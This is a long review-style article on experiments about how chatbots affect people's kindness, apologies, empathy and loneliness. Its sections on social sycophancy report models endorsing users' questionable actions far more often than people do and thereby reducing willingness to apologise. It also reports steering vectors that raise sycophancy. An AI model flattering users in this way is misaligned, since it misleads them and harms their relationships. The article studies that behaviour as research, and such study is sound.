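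A bid is the most time a participant would agree to give, not the time she would ideally give or ends up giving. If every whole number of minutes from 0 to 15 were equally likely to be drawn, a participant who bid 8 would be assigned a task in 9 draws out of 16, one of them lasting zero minutes, and would help for 2.25 minutes on average. Participants may also misunderstand the rules and treat the bid as an ordinary offer of time. Even so, a bid is a better measure than a rating of willingness from 1 to 7, because a participant who bids high may have to spend a quarter of an hour helping.

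The trial's other main outcome is the quality of the help, which can be measured only for participants who complete a helping task. This makes the groups hard to compare. If the high-empathy chatbot persuades some reluctant people to help and they write perfunctory messages, the average quality in that group would fall even though nobody had become a worse helper. A secondary outcome is how many bonus tokens participants donate to a nonprofit organisation, up to a maximum of 150.

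With 150 to 200 people in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations between two groups. If bids have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, that is about a minute and a half. The trial would usually miss an effect of half a minute, or 0.1 standard deviations, which would require nearly 1,600 people per group to detect equally reliably. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about that size on loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, so it would not be surprising if one ten-minute conversation had no larger effect on helping. A null result would therefore be evidence against a large immediate effect, but a small one would still be quite possible.

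The registration, last updated on 11 May 2026, lists the trial as in development, with a planned end date of 2 September 2026, and contains no results. The trial has no human listener, so it can't show whether an empathic chatbot does better or worse than a friend. It measures helping straight after a single conversation, so it misses any habit that might build up over months. The person helped is a stranger in the same study, someone participants have no grudge against.

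## Experiments on conflict, apology and empathy for others

Making up after a quarrel, unlike giving to charity, often requires someone to admit a mistake, and a chatbot given only one side of the story can make that easier or harder. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots side with their users, then tested the consequences in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

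### How often chatbots take the user's side

Earlier research on sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, in which a model excessively affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who says she thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

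The researchers gave three sets of text to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum's verdict was that they were
- 6,560 sentences in which someone mentions a questionable act or plan, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

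For the forum posts, each model simply had to say whether the writer was at fault. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers calculated a rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action ÷ (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly do not)

The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Figures in a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that this is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, human answers affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, so the models were more than twice as likely to take the user's side.

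The rate leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority, so it makes a typical reply look more flattering than it is. When all replies are counted, 12% of the human answers explicitly endorsed the user's action, compared with 19% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's. Most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not.

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The comparison with humans means little, because the human rate was zero by design. Random guessing would also have sided with about half the writers, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The requests for advice are better evidence that models favour the user.

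Models differed most on the questionable acts. They endorsed 47% on average, but the rate ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This wide range suggests a developer's choices can change the rate a good deal. Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have released many new ones since, so these rates may not describe current chatbots.

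In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments established a causal effect but questions the comparison with humans. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, in which people also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

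Meng's objection matters for displacement, because the woman whose friend cancelled their holiday might otherwise have called her sister, who might have taken her side as readily as any chatbot. The objection matters much less for the experiments, which compared replies that affirmed the user with replies that criticised them.

### Three experiments on making amends

In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man at a family Christmas tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants read a reply telling them that they were or weren't in the wrong, and then wrote a message to the other person.

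Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured willingness to repair the relationship. Another experiment, with 801 people, used the same disputes but varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI.

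The remaining 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own. To take part, they had to remember one very similar to an example the researchers gave, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. They then exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as the opposite for the other half. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one. The flattery was realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, endorsed users about as often as the flattering version did.

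The table shows how people who received flattering replies differed from people who received critical ones, in points on the seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Willingness to repair | Belief in being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | −1.45 (28% lower) | +2.04 (62% higher) |
| Imagined dispute, AI or human label | 801 | −1.03 (21% lower) | +1.53 (43% higher) |
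| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | −0.49 (10% lower) | +1.04 (25% higher) |

People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic.

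The live-chat experiment is the best guide to everyday life, and it had the smallest effect. This is unsurprising, because people discussing their own disputes have memories of the other person that a chatbot can't easily override, while people imagining a dispute know only a paragraph about it. A loss of half a point on a seven-point scale after one conversation is still worrying, given how many people ask chatbots about their relationships.

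But like Shi and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots, the experiments had no neutral group, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. A neutral group would have been hard to create, though, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

It is also unclear how many people in the live chat owed anyone an apology. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones, and the researchers sought cases in which either side might have a point. The critical chatbot told everyone that their actions were unjustified. Some participants had presumably done little wrong and may have been right to be less willing to apologise.

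These ratings measure intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later contacted the person they had quarrelled with. The messages they wrote in the imagined disputes are a little closer to behaviour. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. That is a big difference, but the instructions asked writers to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, and it is much easier to apologise to an imaginary person than to a real one.

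The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical one, and fewer than 10% of its replies considered how that person might see things. The critical chatbot considered the other person's view much more often. This may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends, since the flattering chatbot rarely led them to think about the other side. The researchers did not vary this separately, so the explanation is untested.

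### Whether warmth or the AI label changes the effect

If a chatbot influences people by seeming like a person, making it more humanlike should strengthen its influence. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the first imagined-dispute experiment by writing each reply in two styles. In the neutral version of the critical reply, the chatbot told the man in the Christmas dispute that his actions were "poorly thought out". In the warm version, it began with "Hey there", told him he had been in the wrong, and ended with "I'm here for you, and I know you'll handle things better next time" and a heart.

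Style did not significantly affect how willing people were to make amends or how strongly they believed they were right. Flattery made people less willing to make amends in either style, and people who received friendly criticism were about as willing to apologise as those who received blunt criticism.

This supports the theory that unearned affirmation, not warmth, reduces apologies. It also partly answers another of Meng's concerns, that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathic, because the warm critical reply disagreed with the user and still sounded caring. The preprint's figures suggest that a friendly tone increased moral trust (people's belief that the adviser had integrity) when the reply was critical but not when it was flattering.

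The effect of style is uncertain. In the preprint, flattery in the neutral style reduced willingness to repair by 1.34 points. The estimated further reduction from a warm style was 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a further reduction of 0.65 to an improvement of 0.22. The data are therefore compatible with warmth making the harm anywhere from about 50% larger to about 16% smaller. Cheng and colleagues are right that warmth does not explain the effect of sycophancy, but it could still add to it.

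The change in style was also a weak test of social presence. Participants read a single message about someone else's dispute, and a greeting and an emoji probably made few of them feel that someone was there. Even the neutral version of the flattering reply called the man's wish to share his news "understandable", so both versions contained some sympathy. A companion that remembers a user's past quarrels and talks to her aloud every night would have far more social presence than either version.

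In the experiment with labels, everyone read replies written by an AI in the neutral style, but some believed that a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies as better and trusted their source more, much as Rubin and colleagues found with empathic messages. Yet the label did not significantly change how much flattery affected participants' willingness to repair or their belief in being right. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them much, because people can trust an adviser less for being an AI and still be swayed by its advice.

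Together, the two results suggest that apologies depend more on the judgement a reply contains than on who seems to be giving it. Presence could still matter indirectly, but an experiment with a single message can't test this. A user who feels accompanied may confide more about her quarrels and come back more often, and so receive more flattery.

People's beliefs about the adviser's fairness did seem to matter. In the label experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. For each one-point increase in perceived objectivity, flattery reduced willingness to repair by a further 0.52 points, if the researchers did not rescale the objectivity ratings. The researchers measured this belief but did not assign it, so people who found the adviser objective may have differed in other ways. In the live chat, participants described the flattering chatbot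 as objective or unbiased about as often (7% of written comments) as the critical one (8%). This is worrying because users who mistake flattery for a neutral opinion have no reason to discount it.

Earlier research found that humanlike machines can affect how people regard others in general. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour. Participants then rated three plans: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse staff with wristbands. Those who had watched the dancing robot, which seemed to have more of a mind, supported the plans more (3.04 against 2.64 out of 7, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations), though average support was below the midpoint in both groups.

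Kim and McGill think this happens because people's idea of humans shifts slightly towards the machine, which still seems less than fully human. In an experiment with 451 people, the dancing robot led participants to see others as less human when its abilities were ordinary, but the effect reversed when the robot was described as having X-ray and infrared vision. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) therefore recommends that companies emphasise how AI differs from people.

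This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding about style. Kim and McGill asked about workers whom participants would never meet, and no one told participants what to think of them. In the imagined disputes, the reply stated who was to blame, which could easily outweigh any subtle effect of a friendly tone. A chatbot's warmth might therefore slightly change how users see people in general but have little effect on whether they apologise to a particular friend.

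### Empathy for people whom an AI has comforted

A chatbot can also affect people who aren't using it. In *Go Cry to GPT*, Shastry and Gray report four preregistered studies of empathy offloading. One found a correlation only, in which people who thought AI was more capable of empathy offloaded more empathy to it. In another, the researchers changed participants' beliefs about AI's capacity for empathy, and believing it was more capable increased offloading. The belief therefore contributes to offloading and isn't just one that less caring people happen to hold.

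In the other two studies, participants became less willing to empathise with someone after learning that the person had already received emotional support from a language model. They made less effort to take the person's perspective in one study and offered fewer empathic responses in the other. The summary of *Go Cry to GPT* for a psychology conference in May 2026 adds that participants asked fewer empathic questions and were less inclined to help.

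Some of this could be a sensible use of effort. Suppose a man tells a colleague that his father is ill and that he talked it through with ChatGPT the night before. If he now feels better, he needs less comfort than someone who has talked to nobody, and the colleague might reasonably spend her lunch break with that person instead. People make the same judgement, without being accused of neglect, when a friend or relative has already helped.

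But there are good reasons to think it often is a mistake. Rubin and colleagues found that people tend to value support less when they know it comes from an AI, so the man may still want someone at work to ask about his father. His colleague might also learn from the conversation that he needs Thursday off to drive to the hospital, and she can cover his shift, which ChatGPT can't do.

The study that changed people's beliefs about AI provides the clearest evidence of neglect. People who hold back support because they believe AI is capable of empathy are relying on help that the person in distress may not have received, since that person may never have used a chatbot. Their belief gives them no information about what the person needs, unlike knowing that the person has received support.

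The results for people who had confided in an AI have another possible explanation. Participants may think less of someone who takes their troubles to ChatGPT, and people tend to be less generous with those they find odd or pitiable. To distinguish this from offloading, researchers could compare three people with the same trouble: one comforted by an AI, one comforted by a friend and one who asked an AI for comfort but got a useless reply. Participants should offer less to the two who were comforted if they hold back because the need seems met, but less to the two who turned to AI if they disapprove of confiding in a machine.

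An experiment could also test what people do with the effort they save when someone has already talked to an AI. Participants could divide 15 minutes between two people in distress, only one of whom had talked to an AI, or keep some of the time for themselves. Those trying to help where it was most needed would give more time to the person who had received no support, while those glad to avoid the work would keep the time.

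Shastry's *Current Research* describes a three-week diary study of couples that is now under way. In some couples both partners talk to ChatGPT about their issues, and in others only one does. Partners have a continuing interest in each other's happiness and can see whether the chatbot's support has worked, so they may leave less of the comforting to it than strangers in an experiment do. But they also comfort each other far more than strangers do, so even a small reduction could add up.

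### Practising empathy with an AI coach

Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026), but AI can also teach some of those skills. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lend an Ear experiment, in which participants had three four-minute text conversations with an AI playing, for instance, someone who had lost a job or a relative. Between conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach with access to their messages, and they could ask it questions. Others watched two videos of a human coach, each under a minute long. A third group received both, and a control group received neither.

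A language model scored the participants' replies on six habits. The overall score rose when they encouraged the other person to say more, validated feelings or showed understanding, and fell when they gave unrequested advice, turned the conversation to themselves or dismissed feelings. Compared with the control group, the videos raised the score by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. These are large effects for such brief training. However, only 22% of people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of the control group.

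People's skill at expressing empathy was almost unrelated to how empathic they said they were. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model's ratings supported this in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy without knowing how to express it. If so, some people may leave comforting to AI because they fear saying the wrong thing, and coaching could make them more willing to try.

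The scores may exaggerate the benefit, because the coach taught the same habits that the scoring model rewarded. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the scores differed by only one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. The AI coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to these choices implies a figure closer to 58%, which is only slightly better than chance.

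Whether the coach taught the right habits is also debatable. Advice-giving fell sharply after coaching, which Kumar and colleagues count as progress. Yet in the studies from Manchester and Durham, specific suggestions made supportive messages more helpful, while adding validation made no difference. Those messages were single replies, and advice may be more welcome once someone has finished explaining the problem. Lend an Ear can't settle the matter, because the people in distress were language models instructed to act like someone who wanted to feel heard. A real person who has just lost a job might prefer practical help, such as the name of someone who is hiring.

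Coaching by a chatbot could make people write like a chatbot. pilyoung noticed that encouraging remarks such as "You are doing the best you can" became less common after coaching, and thought the replies began to resemble a typical chatbot's. Kumar and colleagues' checks mostly suggest otherwise. Coached participants rarely copied whole phrases from the coach, and the usual chatbot sequence of validation followed by advice did not become more common. In samples of 50 conversations from each group, AI-detection software flagged 6% of the texts by people with the AI coach and 14% of those by the control group.

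Lend an Ear measured how well people comfort someone when an experimenter asks them to, whereas Shastry and Gray measured how much empathy people choose to offer. Someone could become better at comforting others but do it less often. Researchers could test both by coaching half the participants and later introducing each participant to a real person in distress, who in some cases had already talked to an AI. They could then record how long each participant stayed and ask the person in distress whether the participant had helped.

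## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Any effect a chatbot has on how someone treats her friends could be too gradual for a ten-minute experiment to detect. Several teams have therefore assigned people to talk to a chatbot regularly, or to give up AI, for two to six weeks. Fang and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano, Kirk and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues ran four of these trials. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran another, described in the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattering chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app that encourages its users to connect with other people.

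None of the seven teams has reported whether using or giving up a chatbot changed how much participants helped others. The trials are much more informative about how participants felt and how much time they spent with other people.

| Trial | People | Length | System | Comparison | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | ChatGPT, by text or voice | Other voices and topics | Loneliness, socialising, dependence | No significant effect of voice or topic |
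| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Replika | Word games | Loneliness, social health | No overall difference |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | "Sam", a supportive chatbot | Texting a student; a one-sentence journal | Loneliness, mood | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Llama, made warmer or colder | Other versions; a separate one-session study | Liking, attachment, health | Warmth increased attachment but did not improve health |
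| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | GPT-4o, flattering or challenging | Neutral GPT-4o; no AI | Advice-seeking, social satisfaction | Flattery lowered satisfaction, not time with others |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Flourish, a coaching app | Waiting list | Mood, loneliness, belonging | Small improvements |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI assistants | One day without them | Loneliness, contact with people | Less loneliness, more contact |

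### Chatbots compared with games, journals and strangers

Fang and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could be responsible.

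An early version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects of voice or topic. The early analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment because the voice itself affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore meant comparing unusually keen text users with typical voice users, and keen people may differ in other ways too.

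People who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, and people having a bad month may have talked more.

The voices are also a poor test of social presence, because the versions differed in what they told users as well as how they sounded. Automated classifiers judged 47% of text replies to be empathetic, 43% of replies in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. Text replies also suggested social activities more often. The versions with a voice, which is usually a strong social cue, therefore used less supportive wording.

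Guingrich and Graziano included a control group that did not use a chatbot. Participants either chatted with Replika or played word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day, and sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes belonging to a community and being satisfied with one's relationships.

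The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With the 155 people who finished, a simple comparison of the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would usually miss an effect of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues later found for loneliness.

The one difference was that Replika users wanted company and support more than word-game players did after a week (1.95 against 1.46 out of 5) and after two weeks, though not after three. If chatbots reduce helping by satisfying the need for company, Replika users should have wanted company less. The difference may be due to chance, since the researchers compared several outcomes at several times, but it does not support that theory.

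### Why the link with anthropomorphism is not causal proof

Participants in the same trial rated whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano mainly analysed how far these ratings were from neutral, so "very helpful" and "very harmful" counted equally. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human tended to report impacts that were larger (a correlation of 0.52) and more positive.

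The researchers then tested whether anthropomorphism explained why people who wanted company reported more impact. Each extra point of desire for company on the first day was associated with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism (*a*), and each extra point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more reported impact (*b*). The indirect effect was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33).

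Random assignment supports neither step, because everyone in the analysis used Replika and the trial did not randomise how much they wanted company or how human the chatbot seemed. Someone who enjoyed Replika might rate it as both more human and more helpful, even if neither opinion caused the other.

The results for word games make that explanation more plausible. Some players attributed human traits to their game, perhaps because it felt like an opponent, and those who did so more also reported more social impact (*b* = 0.31, almost the same as for Replika). Wordle is unlikely to have taught people habits that they carried over to their families, but a general tendency to give high ratings could produce the link in both groups.

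Replika users who anthropomorphised more also showed no detectable difference in social health. They believed the chatbot had affected their relationships, but their answers about those relationships showed no such effect. Neither questionnaire measured how participants treated other people, so carry-over theory could still be right, but the mediation result is weak evidence for it.

The trial provides little sign that Replika is unusually hard to give up. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than Replika, according to De Freitas. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary people assigned to use a companion chatbot, but not about people who seek one out.

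### Texting a fellow student

Dunn's team recruited students in their first term at university, when many people have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. Each day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam was instructed to be a caring friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

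After two weeks, only students who texted another student had become less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although UBC reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling.

A lack of sympathy from Sam can't explain this. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages contained more empathy than those of the human partners, and that students in both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

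This comes closer than the other trials to measuring help for another person. But it covers only messages to the assigned partner, so it doesn't show whether two weeks with Sam made students more or less helpful to their flatmates.

Li's explanation is attractive, but a fellow student also offers things that Sam can't, such as an invitation to a party. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third exchanged contact details at the end. They may have felt less lonely simply because they had met a potential friend. Researchers could test Li's idea by comparing Sam with a version that asks students for support. If giving support matters, that version should reduce loneliness more, even though neither chatbot can meet students in person. The test is worth trying because, in an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people felt less lonely after helping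 a chatbot.

The result may not apply to people who have nobody to text. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and they lived among hundreds of potential friends. Dunn notes that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults.

### Steering vectors and the multiplier λ

Most trials change a chatbot's manner by rewriting its instructions. Kirk and colleagues wanted to control more precisely how much relationship-seeking behaviour different people received. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes.

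A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers changed the activations at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model's activations. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 they add the full vector, which makes the model respond warmly and invite a bond, and at λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes the model respond coldly and formally. For example, if one activation is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.3, the activation becomes 0.95 at λ = +0.5 and 0.5 at λ = −1.

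Kirk and colleagues found the vector using about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that invited a bond with one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and the distant replies less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. Steering with the vector was also harder to override than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, such as "act more like a tool", models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

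To check the doses, the researchers had 297 people rate the model on six scales, including the four original social presence scales from 1976, such as cold to warm. Ratings rose steadily with λ, and the text stayed coherent. Kirk's trial therefore comes close to randomly assigning social presence as the original theorists measured it, though these ratings measure the chatbot's manner and not whether a user feels accompanied.

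The vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer versions probably also flattered people more. An effect of λ could therefore come from flattery as well as from the model's claims to have feelings or a personal life.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

In the main trial, UK adults talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, from −1 to +1. They also assigned whether people discussed emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons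 between them are less reliable than comparisons within either.

The researchers asked whether people would come to want the AI more while liking it less. Liking is the pleasure of an experience, and wanting is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

After the first conversation, people rated warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than cold ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones. Developers who choose between models after a single conversation would overestimate how much people will enjoy the warm one a month later.

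Wanting, by contrast, increased over the weeks. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher for warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially by warm versions. Those who had talked to warm versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

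Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI, which makes it less alarming. People may feel sad at the end of any daily routine, but that sadness can't explain why warm versions produced more distress than cold ones, since everyone's routine ended at the same time.

Attachment peaked at λ = +0.5. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because it showed too much emotion or claimed experiences a machine could not have had. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at λ = 0.28. Models had been getting warmer since 2023, so developers were moving towards the level that people found most engaging.

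Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time but earned no extra pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the one-session study. Some of this was surely politeness, as with Nass's participants and their computers. Warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

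Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. To compare groups, they calculated a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the pattern in the exposed group − share in the comparison group)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, meaning one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version. It was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one, a difference of about 9 percentage points. "Harm" is a strong word here, because the researchers sorted people by whether their liking and wanting went up or down, so someone who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly more bored could count. Emotional dependence usually means real distress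 or the loss of other support.

### Health, memory and carry-over

Participants completed standard questionnaires about wellbeing, anxiety, depression, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warm versions did not improve either score compared with cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small effects, so this null result is far more informative than Guingrich and Graziano's. But everyone in the comparison talked to an AI for similar periods. If the conversations reduced time with friends equally in all groups, the comparison would not show it.

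Warm versions put people in a better mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than people in the one-session study, while the politics group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

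Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed when the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 when it had none, but this had no detectable effect on their health or on how engaging or likeable they found it. It made the AI seem only slightly more like a friend. Warm versions without memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a warm manner may be enough to make users feel known.

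The trial also tests carry-over theory better than Guingrich and Graziano's correlation does, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a warm version. A month of talking to one made AI seem more conscious by 11 points out of 100 and increased belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points. If carry-over were strong, these changes should have affected how participants got on with other people, but their social health hardly changed.

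This counts against a large effect in one direction. It doesn't refute the theory, because good effects on some people and bad effects on others would leave the average unchanged. The social questionnaires also barely measure kindness. The one on connectedness covers how many relatives and friends people see and could call on for help, but not whom they have helped.

Kirk and colleagues ran a weekly task in which participants discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they are keeping the results for another paper. The task was designed to measure persuasion, so the results may show whether a warm AI is better at talking people into donating. They would not show whether people become more generous after conversations about something else, which the registered spillover trial is meant to test.

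### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether repeated flattery from a chatbot makes other people seem disappointing. Participants had 12 conversations with GPT-4o over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The researchers used a flattering version that supported the user's views, a challenging version that questioned them, and a neutral version in which a model removed any remaining validation from each reply.

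After three weeks, people who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations), but they spent about as much time with others. If the lower satisfaction continued for months, they might start to see less of their friends.

This fits the theory that people compare their friends with a chatbot. With the neutral version, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the flattering version, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a mediation analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, although the trial did not randomise how understood people felt. Participants felt better understood by the flattering version than by the neutral one, but flattery did not significantly change how well they thought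 other people understood them.

The researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly, but the trial's group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The reported comparison therefore doesn't show whether flattery reduced satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

In an earlier experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering version led people to expect that it would take more effort to make a chosen friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26). People who feel this way might be less inclined to discuss the problem with someone close to them.

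Cheng and colleagues' experiments on apologies compared flattery with criticism but had no neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with a neutral conversation in a further experiment with 1,099 people. One flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Criticism may therefore explain a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, but the question remains open because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

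The flattering version gave less prosocial and more self-focused advice than the other versions, and people were more inclined to act on it. Such advice could plausibly make users less helpful. To find out whether it does, the researchers would have needed to ask the friend whom the user had considered refusing to help.

### An app that directs users to other people

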